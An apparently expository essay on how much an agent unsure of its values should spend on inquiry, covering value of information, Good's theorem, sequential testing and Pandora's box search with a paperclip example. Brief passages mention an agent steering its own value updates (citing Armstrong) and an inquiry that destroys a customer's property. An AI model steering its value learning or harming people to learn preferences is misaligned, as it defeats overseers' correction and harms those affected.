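# How much an agent should spend on finding out what to value

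## An agent that is unsure what it should value

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, an organisation or a computer program, should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. In textbook problems, the agent is usually unsure about the facts but certain of its goals. Real agents are often unsure about their goals as well. For example, a doctor may not know what her patient cares about most, and an AI system may have only a rough idea of what its user wants. Such an agent can investigate before it acts, but investigating uses time and resources that it also needs to pursue its goals, so it has to judge how much to investigate.

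In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) distinguish uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about one's own values, or value uncertainty. They think value uncertainty has received far less formal treatment, although agents of every kind face it.

### Paperclips or staples

An agent controls 100 units of a resource, such as steel wire and the machine time to shape it. It should make either paperclips or staples but does not know which. It gives paperclips a probability of 0.6 and staples 0.4. Each unit it uses on the right product is worth 1, and each unit it uses on the wrong one is worth 0.

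It can back the favourite and turn all the wire into paperclips. That brings in 100 if paperclips are right and nothing if they are not, which averages out at 60. It can divide the wire; an even split brings in 50 whichever product is right. Or it can investigate first and act with what is left. If an inquiry costs 10 units and settles the matter, the agent puts the other 90 into the right product and gets 90. If the same answer costs 50 units, the agent ends up with 50 and would have done better to guess. (The break-even price of a complete answer is 40.)

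The paperclips come from a stock example in writing about AI. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, counting each clip in proportion to how long it lasts. The agent with the wire ignores how long things last and, unlike the paperclip maximizer, is unsure what it should value.

### Utility, credence and evidence

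A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent in the example has two candidates, meaning utility functions that it thinks may be the right one. If the agent spends *p* units on paperclips and *s* units on staples, the paperclip function assigns the outcome *p* and the staple function assigns it *s*. Both functions are linear, so the hundredth unit adds as much as the first.

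The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. All-paperclips has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Orthodox decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which may not be the action most likely to turn out best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure has a utility of 100, relief 90 and death −100, then drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0, and drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be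 better.

Like drug A, the even split of the wire is a safe middle option, but it scores 50 and the gamble scores 60. The split does worse than drug A because half the wire has only half the value of all of it, while drug A keeps nine tenths of the value of a cure. The split could beat the gamble if the first few units mattered more than the later ones.

Jill's case also separates two meanings of "ought". Relative to the facts, she ought to give whichever drug is the cure, but relative to her beliefs, she ought to give A. The same distinction applies to the agent with the wire. If staples are right, making paperclips was a mistake relative to the facts, even though it was the best choice given what the agent believed. The agent can bring what it ought to do given its beliefs closer to what it ought to do given the facts only by investigating.

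A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim, here 0.6 for "paperclips are right". The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the standard model, in which credences obey the rules of probability and the agent revises them by Bayesian updating. This means the agent raises its credence in a claim to the extent that new evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

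Suppose that the agent can consult an old order book, and that the last entry in such books matches the right product 80% of the time. Among 100 agents in this position, paperclips are right for 60 and staples for 40. The last entry is "staples" for 32 of the 40 and, wrongly, for 12 of the 60. So 44 agents see "staples", and staples are right for 32 of them. An agent that sees "staples" should therefore raise its credence in staples from 0.4 to about 0.73 and change its plan. An agent that sees "paperclips" should raise its credence in paperclips from 0.6 to about 0.86 and keep its plan. The agent follows the book in both cases, so overall it is right 80% of the time. If consulting the book uses 10 units, the agent's expected utility is 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is lower than if it used the same 10 units to get a certain answer, but higher than if it guessed.

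Reading the book may raise or lower the agent's credence in paperclips, but the possible new credences, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.6, which is its credence before reading. If the agent expected a different average, it should already have changed its credence.

### Doubt about values as doubt about which function applies

The calculations above treat uncertainty about goals like uncertainty about facts. Researchers in several fields came up with this approach. London and Mohseni trace one version to the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in the 1970s modelled an agent's values as an unknown quantity that the agent learns about by Bayesian updating. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller 2013, first presented in 2000) treats a person's utility for an outcome as another uncertain quantity with a probability distribution, so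 that a computer advising the person can work out whether to ask them another question.

Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an agent whose utility function takes different values in different possible worlds. In the entry's deliberately silly example, eating cake has a utility of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald, so the agent has a reason to study political history. The agent with the wire might have the rule "if the customer ordered paperclips, count paperclips; if the customer ordered staples, count staples". It is then unsure what the customer ordered, which is a plain fact, and the fixed rule turns that fact into a goal. The agent can be unsure about the rule too, with a further rule for choosing between rules, but it eventually needs a rule that it takes as given.

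It also needs evidence. Arbital's condition is that some conceivable observation could resolve the doubt. Suppose the right utility function depends on a fair coin that somebody flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed. If the agent sees no way of learning how the coin fell, it will act from then on as if it had a single, certain utility function, half of one candidate plus half of the other. A mixture is a credence-weighted sum of the candidates, treated as one utility function. For the wire, the mixture is 0.6*p* + 0.4*s*.

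An agent whose final goal is that mixture and an agent that is unsure between the two candidates will both turn 100 units of wire into paperclips if they have to act at once. If somebody offers to tell them which candidate is right in exchange for 10 units, the unsure agent accepts, while the other keeps its wire because it has nothing to learn. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same comparison to define the value of learning a reward function, the machine-learning counterpart of a utility function. This value is the most that the agent can expect if it learns the right function before acting, minus the most that it can expect if it acts on the average one. The difference is never negative, provided that learning uses no resources.

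An observation helps only if it is more likely under one candidate than under the other, and the agent must have some idea by how much. The order book qualifies because its entries match the right product 80% of the time. If they matched it half the time, the agent could read every page and stay at 0.6. A machine's designers must also decide what it should count as evidence about the goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for instance, has the agent treat its reward signal as evidence about the true utility function. A chess program that does not know at first which positions are good can infer this from the rewards that follow them. The inference depends on the accuracy of the signal, and the reward the program observes may differ from the one the referee issued.

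Linking observations to values is harder for moral questions, because nobody agrees on what observation would favour one ethical theory over another. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) train simple agents that divide their credence between ethical theories. The agents use fixed credences, which a designer or a survey of the people affected might supply. They can weigh the theories against each other but cannot investigate them. Ecoffet and Lehman leave agents that revise their own credences to later research.

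London and Mohseni object instead to the fixed list of candidates. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange, and each sees only two options, to divide it or to fight for the whole. On reflection they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange suits both. They have noticed distinctions that their first description of the options left out, rather than learned which of two known utility functions is right. The agent with the wire cannot make this kind of discovery, because its list is complete from the start.

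### What investigating costs

The most obvious drawback of the inquiry is that it uses up resources. If the agent uses ten units of wire to find out what to value, it can't make them into paperclips or staples.

Inquiry also takes time, and the delay can use up resources even when the inquiry itself does not. If an agent has 100 units of wire and two rust away each day, an answer that uses no wire but takes ten days leaves it with 80. Thinking takes time too. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* treats the choice between refining a result further and acting on it as a separate decision, which a program should make with its deadlines in view. Asking a person can take hours. Chajewska and Koller studied prenatal testing, where a full account of someone's preferences covers 108 distinct outcomes, or 66 after they dropped the very unlikely ones. Interviewers got through about 10 outcomes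 an hour, so even the shorter list would take one patient more than six hours, and practitioners told them that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few. Their remedy was to start from other patients' answers and ask each new patient far fewer questions.

However, an agent can gather resources while it waits to learn what to value. *Resource gathering and precorriged agents* describes an agent that considers it equally likely that it wants more paperclips or fewer. The expected gain and loss from making one cancel out, so it makes none and gathers resources to use once it knows which it wants. The agent with the wire has a fixed stock, and waiting does not add to it.

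The inquiry can also do harm. The two prenatal tests in Chajewska and Koller's study both carry a risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate test carries the higher risk. Those tests provide information about the fetus rather than about anyone's values, but an inquiry into values can also do damage. The agent might learn what its customer wants by melting down the customer's paperclips and watching for a complaint. Such harm is hard to estimate in advance because its size can depend on the answer the agent is looking for. For example, melting the paperclips does no harm if only staples matter.

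### A common scale

The calculations so far depend on the example's stipulation that a unit of wire put to good use as staples is worth exactly as much as a unit put to good use as paperclips. A utility function does not by itself determine how its units compare with those of another function. If every number in the staple function were multiplied by ten, an agent that cared only about staples would make the same choices, but the multiplication would matter once the two functions were added together.

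Ecoffet and Lehman explain that if one theory's values are in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the theory with the smaller unit gets bigger numbers and undue weight in the sum. A difference in scale much smaller than a factor of a million can change the choice in the example. If a unit put into staples were worth more than 1.5 when staples are right, all-staples would beat all-paperclips, with no change in the credences. The scale also changes the value of an answer. At exactly 1.5, learning the right product would raise the agent's expected utility from 60 to 120, compared with 60 to 100 on the original scale. Boutilier (2003) found the same sensitivity in programs that choose on a user's behalf by averaging over the utility functions the user might have. Their decisions depend on exactly how the programmer has written each function down.

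Two kinds of office supplies can easily be compared on a common scale, such as price, but whether rival moral theories share a scale is disputed. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on comparisons between theories. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that a theory about maximising welfare and a theory about obeying rules may have no common scale, and they turn to voting schemes for such cases. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, goes further and argues that, on very weak assumptions about what a moral theory is, an expected value taken across moral theories is undefined. If Côté is right, the calculation in the wire example can't be applied to moral uncertainty without a substitute for expected value.

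Even with the scale granted, the agent must decide how many of its 100 units to spend on an answer that may be wrong. If the inquiry comes in stages, it must also decide when to stop and start the machines. At some point it may do better to make some of each product than to keep looking. A further question is whether anyone, including the agent, should trust the answer it reaches. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values is selecting its future values, and its current values can give it a motive to steer the result.

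## 1920s to 1967: why information has value and why that value has a ceiling

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether people should prefer to act on the probability that rests on more evidence, and found the question perplexing. Someone who correctly works out a probability from little evidence has made no mistake, so it is not obvious what she gains by collecting more. Over the next five decades, several writers, some of them unaware of the others, reached the answer that an agent that looks at free evidence before it chooses can expect to do at least as well as it would by choosing straight away. Torsell (2024) traces this history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

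*Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990) gives an early proof. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, wrote it on two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and a journal printed it in 1990. He treats the expected utility of an agent's best action as a function of the agent's credence. For the agent with the wire, the graph of this function is V-shaped. If its credence in paperclips is *p*, its expected utility is 100*p* from paperclips and 100(1 − *p*) from staples, and it chooses whichever is larger. The graph is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where the agent's expected utility is 50, and at *p* = 0.6 it is 60.

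If the agent reads the order book from the last section for free, its credence in paperclips rises to about 0.86 with probability 0.56 and falls to about 0.27 with probability 0.44. The V has heights of 86 and 73 at these two points, and their probability-weighted average is 80. This is the height at 0.6 of the straight line joining the points, and the value of reading the book is the gap of 20 between that line and the V below it. The gap can never be negative, because a curve made of the highest of several straight lines never rises above a segment joining two of its points. The V is such a curve, since the expected utility of each action is a straight line in *p* and the agent always takes the highest.

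Ramsey assumed that the agent could adjust its actions finely, so that any change in its credence would change the best action a little. Under that assumption, all relevant evidence has some value. The agent with the wire is choosing between paperclips and staples, so weak evidence may be worth nothing to it. If the book were right only 55% of the time, reading "staples" would raise the agent's credence in staples from 0.4 to 0.45, and the agent would still make paperclips. The book is worth consulting only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

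Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who had visited Cambridge in 1929–30, published a related argument in 1931. Torsell illustrates it with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins 30%, and the average coin 50%, so 40 of every 100 coins are red. A bettor who cannot see the colours can expect to call 50 of 100 flips correctly. One who can see them calls heads on red and tails on blue, and can expect to be right 74 times, 32 on red and 42 on blue. In her first version of the argument, Hosiasson assumed that the probabilities matched the actual frequencies of heads and tails. She preferred a second version that compares expected gains and drops this assumption.

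However, an expected gain does not mean that every agent gains. In every 100 agents, 12 switch to staples by mistake after reading the order book, and they would have done better not to read it.

### Comparing inquiries

An agent may also have to choose between inquiries. In papers of 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one inquiry is at least as good as another for every agent, whatever its credences and goals. Suppose somebody copies the order book carelessly and swaps one entry in four, so that the copy is right only 65% of the time. Anyone who owns the original can make such a copy by swapping entries at random, so nobody can do better with the copy than with the original. Blackwell proved that one inquiry is at least as good as another for every agent only if adding noise to its results can reproduce the results of the other.

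Many pairs of inquiries fail this test. For example, the agent might ask a clerk instead of reading the book. The clerk mentions staples half the time when the customer wants them, and never otherwise. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.5 in paperclips averages 80 with the book and 75 with the clerk. An agent that starts at 0.9 averages 95 with the clerk but only 90 with the book, because no entry could change its mind. At 0.6, the two are worth the same. Blackwell's ordering ranks neither above the other, because which one is better depends on the agent's starting credence.

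It does rank the full answer above both, because somebody who knows which product is right can imitate the book, the clerk, or any other inquiry into the same question by adding the right kind of noise to that answer.

### The price of the full answer

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), turned these ideas into a procedure for business decisions. They calculated what a full answer and a particular sample would each be worth, then subtracted the sample's cost from its value.

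The value of perfect information is the expected utility of choosing after learning the full answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. If *P*(*i*) is the agent's credence in candidate *i*, and *u*(*a*, *i*) is the utility of action *a* when candidate *i* is right, then the value is

$$\sum_i P(i)\,\max_a u(a,i)\;-\;\max_a \sum_i P(i)\,u(a,i).$$

The agent picks the best action for each candidate separately in the first term, but must pick one action for all of them in the second. For the wire, the first term is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100 and the second is 60, so the full answer is worth 40. No investigation can be worth more. Whatever evidence the agent gathers, the action it then takes cannot beat the best one for candidate *i* if candidate *i* is right. The agent's average over the candidates therefore cannot exceed 100, and the agent can get 60 without investigating.

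The most the agent should give up for the full answer is also 40 units of wire, the break-even amount from the last section. For a less reliable inquiry, this maximum can differ from the expected utility the inquiry adds. Reading the order book for free adds 20, but the agent should be willing to give up as many as 25 units to read it, because the remaining 75 units, used correctly 80% of the time, bring in 60. The maximum is higher than 20 because each unit the agent gives up would have been worth only 0.8 to it.

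The 40 is also what the agent expects to lose by guessing, since it has a 40% chance of wasting all 100 units. It expects to lose less as it becomes surer, so the full answer is worth 10 at a credence of 0.9 and 1 at 0.99. Evidence reduces the value of further evidence in the same way. After reading "paperclips" in the book, the agent would gain about 14 from the full answer, and after reading "staples" about 27. The average, weighted by the probability of each reading, is 20, which is the original 40 minus the 20 that the book provided.

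In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, puts the ceiling to practical use. He imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and he asks how much a company should pay for the answer. No real study can do better than the clairvoyant, so the company should spend no more than that price on studying the quantity. Howard compares the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers measure real ones.

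In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Its costs may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its costs in advance would add only 1/96, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but the company can act on that information more effectively because it can choose whether to win the contract by bidding just below the rival.

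Knowing both quantities would add 29/96, which is more than 1/96 and 27/96 together. Each ceiling therefore applies to only one question, and an agent cannot find the ceiling for two questions by adding their separate ceilings. If the agent with the wire were also unsure which of its machines worked, settling both questions could be worth more than 40.

### Good's proof

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised Keynes's question again, with a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins, given only that the champion jockey is riding, may differ from the probability given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why, if both can be correct, the bettor should use the one based on more evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The mathematics was not new, since Leonard Savage had already proved a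 version of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer. In Torsell's account, Good thought his main contribution was to connect using all available evidence with maximising expected utility. Good treated an agent's existing evidence as a record it can look up. Consulting the record is then one more observation, which is worth making as long as it requires almost no resources.

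The proof compares two numbers. If the agent acts now, it gets

$$\max_a \sum_i P(i)\,u(a,i).$$

Suppose instead that it first makes a free observation with possible results *k*. After seeing result *k*, it has new credences *P*(*i* | *k*) and takes the action that is best by them. Before it looks, it can expect to get

$$\sum_k P(k)\,\max_a \sum_i P(i\mid k)\,u(a,i).$$

By Bayes' rule, *P*(*k*) × *P*(*i* | *k*) equals *P*(*i*) × *P*(*k* | *i*), the probability that candidate *i* is right and the observation gives result *k*. The expected utility of looking first is therefore

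$$\sum_k \max_a \sum_i P(i)\,P(k\mid i)\,u(a,i).$$

Whichever candidate is right, the probabilities of the results add up to 1. Splitting the first number up by results therefore leaves it unchanged, and the expected utility of acting now is

$$\max_a \sum_k \sum_i P(i)\,P(k\mid i)\,u(a,i).$$

The last two expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over results. An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result, while an agent that acts now has to use one action for all of them. The agent that looks first could still pick that same action every time, so it cannot do worse. It does strictly better unless a single action is best for every result that might occur.

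The order book shows the two orders of calculation side by side. Each cell below is the part of a plan's expected utility that comes from cases with that entry.

| | Entry "paperclips" | Entry "staples" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| All staples | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Better plan for each entry | 48 | 32 | 80 |

The larger of the first two totals is 60, the expected utility of guessing. Adding the larger number from each column gives 80, the expected utility of reading first.

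### What the proof takes for granted

Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, expects to go on doing both, and gives up nothing to make the observation. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion clearly false as Good stated it and examines the proof's assumptions.

An observation counts as free only if it leaves the agent's situation unchanged. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment but lights it early to make sure it is dry, which uses it up.

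The condition on updating is more flexible. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain, such as a glimpse of a smudged entry. Skyrms goes further and doesn't specify what kind of experience changes the agent's mind. He requires only that the agent trust the change, meaning that if it learned its credence in a claim was going to be 0.8, it would adopt 0.8 at once. Its expected future credence then equals its present one, and the theorem follows from Ramsey's argument about the shape of the curve.

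An agent that distrusts its own future reasoning does not satisfy this condition. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is convinced that a parasite in his brain will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. He also imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst option. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent that is merely unsure whether it will update correctly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the agent with the wire thinks it may unknowingly read every entry in the order book as its opposite. It will choose the right product 80% of the time if it reads the book correctly, and 20% if it reads it backwards. If it thinks the chance of reading backwards is more than one in three, it expects less than 60 from opening the book and should leave it shut.

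The theorem also depends on which version of expected utility the agent maximises. Savage's version keeps states of the world separate from the agent's actions. Skyrms finds that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A player who follows evidential decision theory takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. Suppose the predictor offers him a look inside before he chooses, and her forecasts are just as reliable for players who look. He knows that after looking he would take both boxes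 whatever he saw, which would be evidence that the closed box is empty, so he declines. Agents that maximise expected utility in Savage's sense have no such reason to refuse, although some risk-averse agents do.

### Why an agent should not spend everything on the answer

An agent that meets all of Good's conditions should accept any free answer, but it should still limit what it spends on answers. An answer is worth only as much as it improves on what the agent would have achieved by guessing, so in the wire example even a free answer is worth at most 40. The agent also needs wire to act on what it learns. If it spends 95 of its 100 units on finding out what to make, it has only five left to make it with, and if it spends all 100, the answer is useless.

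Which reason matters more depends on how well the agent could do by guessing. Suppose it is choosing among a thousand equally likely products instead of two. A guess then has an expected utility of 0.1, and the full answer is worth 99.9, nearly as much as the wire itself. The agent should be willing to spend up to 99.9 units of wire on the answer. The option of guessing barely lowers this limit, and the need to keep some wire for the product is almost the only constraint.

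So a ceiling on the value of information can be high, and it rises with the stakes. With a million units of wire and the original two candidates, the full answer is worth 400,000 units, and a careful agent could rationally use that many on investigating. If the stock stays at 100 units but each unit is worth ten times as much, the ceiling in utility rises from 40 to 400. The most wire the agent should use stays at 40 units, because each unit it gives up is also worth ten times as much. A fixed amount of some other harm, such as damage to the customer's property, does become easier to justify as the stakes rise.

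### Where the ceiling gives way

If an agent has a finite list of actions and candidates and gives every outcome a finite utility, the value of perfect information is finite. It may be infinite if the list of candidates is endless and utility is unbounded. For example, an agent with 100 units of wire might have an endless list of products it could make, with credence 1/2 that the first is the right one, 1/4 that the second is, 1/8 that the third is, and so on. Each unit of wire is worth 2 if the first product is right and the agent makes it, 4 for the second, 8 for the third, and so on. Making any one product has an expected utility of 100, because the value doubles each time the credence halves. But if the agent will learn which product is right before it chooses, each possibility adds 100 to its expected utility, and the total is infinite. Perfect information therefore has infinite value,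 although every particular answer leads to a finite payoff.

The agent would then give up 99.99 of its 100 units for the answer, since the remaining hundredth of a unit would still have infinite expected utility in the right use. The only limit is that the agent must keep something to act with, because there is no cap on what the answer could add. (If guessing also had infinite expected utility, the value of information would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.) Unbounded utility alone does not cause this problem. A utility function that counts paperclips has no upper bound, but an agent with 100 units of wire can make only a finite number of them.

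Another exception is an agent that values knowledge for its own sake. Skyrms mentions that knowledge may be an end in itself before he turns to its use in making decisions, and Good's theorem covers only that use. If the agent with the wire gets an extra 20 just from knowing the answer, it should spend up to 60 units on it instead of 40. If it gets an extra 60 or more, it can rationally spend all its wire and make nothing, because the answer is worth having even with no wire left to use it on.

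Some goals need no resources. Suppose the agent must decide whether to tell the customer an unwelcome truth or keep quiet, the right choice is worth 100, and neither candidate gives any value to wire. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the full answer is still worth at most 40. But since the wire has no other use, the agent would use up all of it on an inquiry that raised its chance of choosing rightly from 60% to 61%. The same applies to any loss that the candidates leave out. If neither of them counts damage to the customer's property, the agent has no reason to turn down the inquiry that melts down his paperclips.

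## 1945 to 2021: when to stop looking, and what deciding to stop costs

The agent with the wire should give up at most 40 units for a complete answer. But most inquiries produce an answer in pieces, and after each piece the agent can either act or look further. Suppose it has no order book and can only ask the factory's workers what the customer wanted. Each worker names the right product 60% of the time, independently of the others, and each interview uses up one unit of wire. The agent needs a stopping rule, which specifies at each point of an investigation whether to continue or act.

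### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

Statisticians traditionally fixed the number of observations before they began. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the alternative to a wartime problem at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes tests in which, after every observation, the experimenter accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or makes another observation. In the best-known version, the sequential probability ratio test, the experimenter calculates the ratio of the probability of the observations so far under one hypothesis to their probability under the other, and stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit.

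The agent can use the same method. A worker is 1.5 times as likely to say "paperclips" when paperclips are right as when they are wrong, so each "paperclips" answer multiplies the agent's odds on paperclips by 1.5, and each "staples" answer divides them by 1.5. The agent starts with odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose it stops when the odds reach about 5 to 1 either way. This takes three more "paperclips" answers than "staples" answers, or five more "staples" answers than "paperclips" answers. The agent then conducts 12.4 interviews on average and chooses the right product 83.5% of the time, which gives it an expected utility of 73.1.

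If the agent had to fix the number of interviews in advance, the best it could do is 67.9, with 12 interviews. It would need 22 to be right as often as it is with the sequential rule. The sequential rule saves wire in the easy cases, such as when the first three workers all say "paperclips" and the agent stops at three.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the saving over a fixed-length test in an idealised case, where a noisy signal drifts steadily up or down and the tester must find out which. If both kinds of error must be equally rare, the sequential test shortens the average observation time by between 36% and 75%. The saving is 41% for a test that is right 80% of the time, 51% at 95% and 58% at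 99%. After that it rises very slowly, reaching 70% only at an error rate of about two in ten million. These are averages, and a tester who gets conflicting evidence may take longer than the fixed-length test would have. The saving can almost vanish when the tester tolerates one kind of error much less than the other, as an agent might if making staples by mistake did far more harm than making paperclips by mistake.

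### Pricing the whole plan

Wald's test takes the acceptable error rates as given. An agent that pays for its evidence has to derive them from what is at stake, and the general rule is to continue while the best plan of further inquiry is worth more than it costs. Let *V*(*p*, *w*) be the expected utility of an agent that has a credence of *p* in paperclips and *w* units of wire, and that makes the best decision at every later step. If an interview costs *c* units, then

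$$V(p,w)=\max\Big\{\,w\max(p,\,1-p),\;\sum_k P(k)\,V(p_k,\,w-c)\Big\},$$

where *p*ₖ is the agent's credence after answer *k*. The left-hand option is to act now. The right-hand option is to ask one more worker and then carry on in the best way. The agent can solve the equation by working backwards from the last interview it could afford. This method is called dynamic programming, and QuantEcon applies it to Wald's problem.

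The agent does worse in this example if it follows a simpler rule and stops when the next question alone would gain less than it uses up. If the first worker interviewed says "paperclips", the agent keeps its plan. If the worker says "staples", the agent's odds fall from 1.5:1 to even, and it still has no reason to switch. Since neither answer would change the plan, one interview by itself gains nothing, and an agent that evaluates questions one at a time never asks any. It guesses and gets 60 units, 13 less than with the sequential rule.

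Two interviews are worth 4.8 units if they are free. Both workers say "staples" in 24% of cases. Staples are right in 14.4% of all cases and paperclips in the other 9.6%, so switching to staples when both workers say "staples" makes the agent right 4.8 percentage points more often. At one unit per interview, the agent can ask one worker, stop if the answer is "paperclips", and ask a second only if it is "staples". This plan's expected utility is 63.9, slightly more than the 63.5 from always asking two.

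In a fixed series of interviews, the third again adds nothing, and the fourth brings the total value to 8.3. The value of the next question can also rise as the agent learns more. It is zero before anyone has answered, but 10 units after one worker answers "staples", because the agent is then evenly divided and asking a second worker would raise its chance of being right from 50% to 60%.

### Small amounts of information

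In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that this pattern is common. Under their assumptions, the marginal value of information is zero when an agent has none. Chade and Schlee (2000) point out in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that the value of useful information must therefore at some point grow faster than its quantity. The order book from the earlier sections fits this pattern, since a free look is worth nothing up to an accuracy of 60%, and every percentage point above that adds one unit.

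Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why some evidence is worth nothing to an agent with a limited number of worthwhile actions. Each action is best over a range of credences, and evidence that leaves the agent inside its current range cannot improve its choice. The exception is an agent on the border between two ranges. To an agent with a credence of exactly 0.5, even an informant who is right 51% of the time would be worth one unit.

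Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many possible states and signals, and economists have since looked for the conditions the result needs. Chade and Schlee extended it beyond finite cases in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002). De Lara and Gilotte's *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) gave a sufficient condition that depends only on the source of information and not on the agent's preferences. Where that condition holds, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever the agent's goals are.

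Whitmeyer objects that the result depends on how information is measured. He measures it by how much the evidence is expected to change the agent's credences, for instance by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. He also assumes that, for any given amount of information, the agent gets the most useful evidence. Under these assumptions, the value of information never shows increasing returns, and even the smallest amount is worth something.

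This is because a small amount of information can be a small chance of learning a lot. One worker's opinion provides about 3% as much information as the full answer, measured by entropy. That opinion is worth nothing to the agent, but a 3% chance of the full answer is worth just over one unit. When Whitmeyer instead assumes that each amount of information comes from the least useful evidence, small amounts are again worthless from almost every starting point. An agent that can choose its questions should therefore favour those that might settle the matter, even if they usually don't, over those that reliably shift its opinion a little.

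### Choosing which source to open next

In one well-known problem, looking a single step ahead is enough. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines Pandora with several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. She pays a fee to open a box and may have to wait to see inside. When she stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, which is the size of the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening that one box. If there is no delay, the reservation price *z* of a box with fee *c* and unknown reward *x* satisfies

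$$c=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x-z,\,0)\big].$$

A box's reservation price is the value *z* at which the fee for opening the box equals the expected amount by which its reward exceeds *z*. Pandora can work out each box's price without considering the other boxes. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when she has found a reward above the reservation price of every box still closed.

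The option worth less on its own can come first in the resulting order. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop one or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves the company 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But the company should develop omega first, because omega's reservation price is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

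The company tries omega first because a success would end the search, and after a failure it can still try alpha. Only the upper end of a box's possible rewards affects its reservation price. For a box that contains a reward *R* with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, the price is *R* − *c*/*p* if there is no delay. An agent investigating several possible goals might likewise start with one that is unlikely to be right but would be worth far more than the others if it were.

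However, Weitzman assumes that the boxes are independent, and rival answers to one question about values usually depend on each other. If the agent with the wire learns that paperclips are wrong, it also learns that staples are right. Weitzman lists other omissions, including research that the searcher can abandon halfway and rewards that she can collect before the search ends. He warns that the rule does not generalise easily.

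In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) drops the requirement that Pandora open a box before taking it. Suppose she already has an offer of 50, and a box that costs 20 to open contains either 100 or 20 with equal probability. Under Weitzman's rules she opens it, because she expects 75 less the fee of 20, or 55. If she can take the box unopened, she should, because she then expects 60. Doval finds that this option may change both the order of search and the stopping rule. The agent with the wire is in a similar position, since it can start making paperclips without asking anybody.

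### The best share to spend

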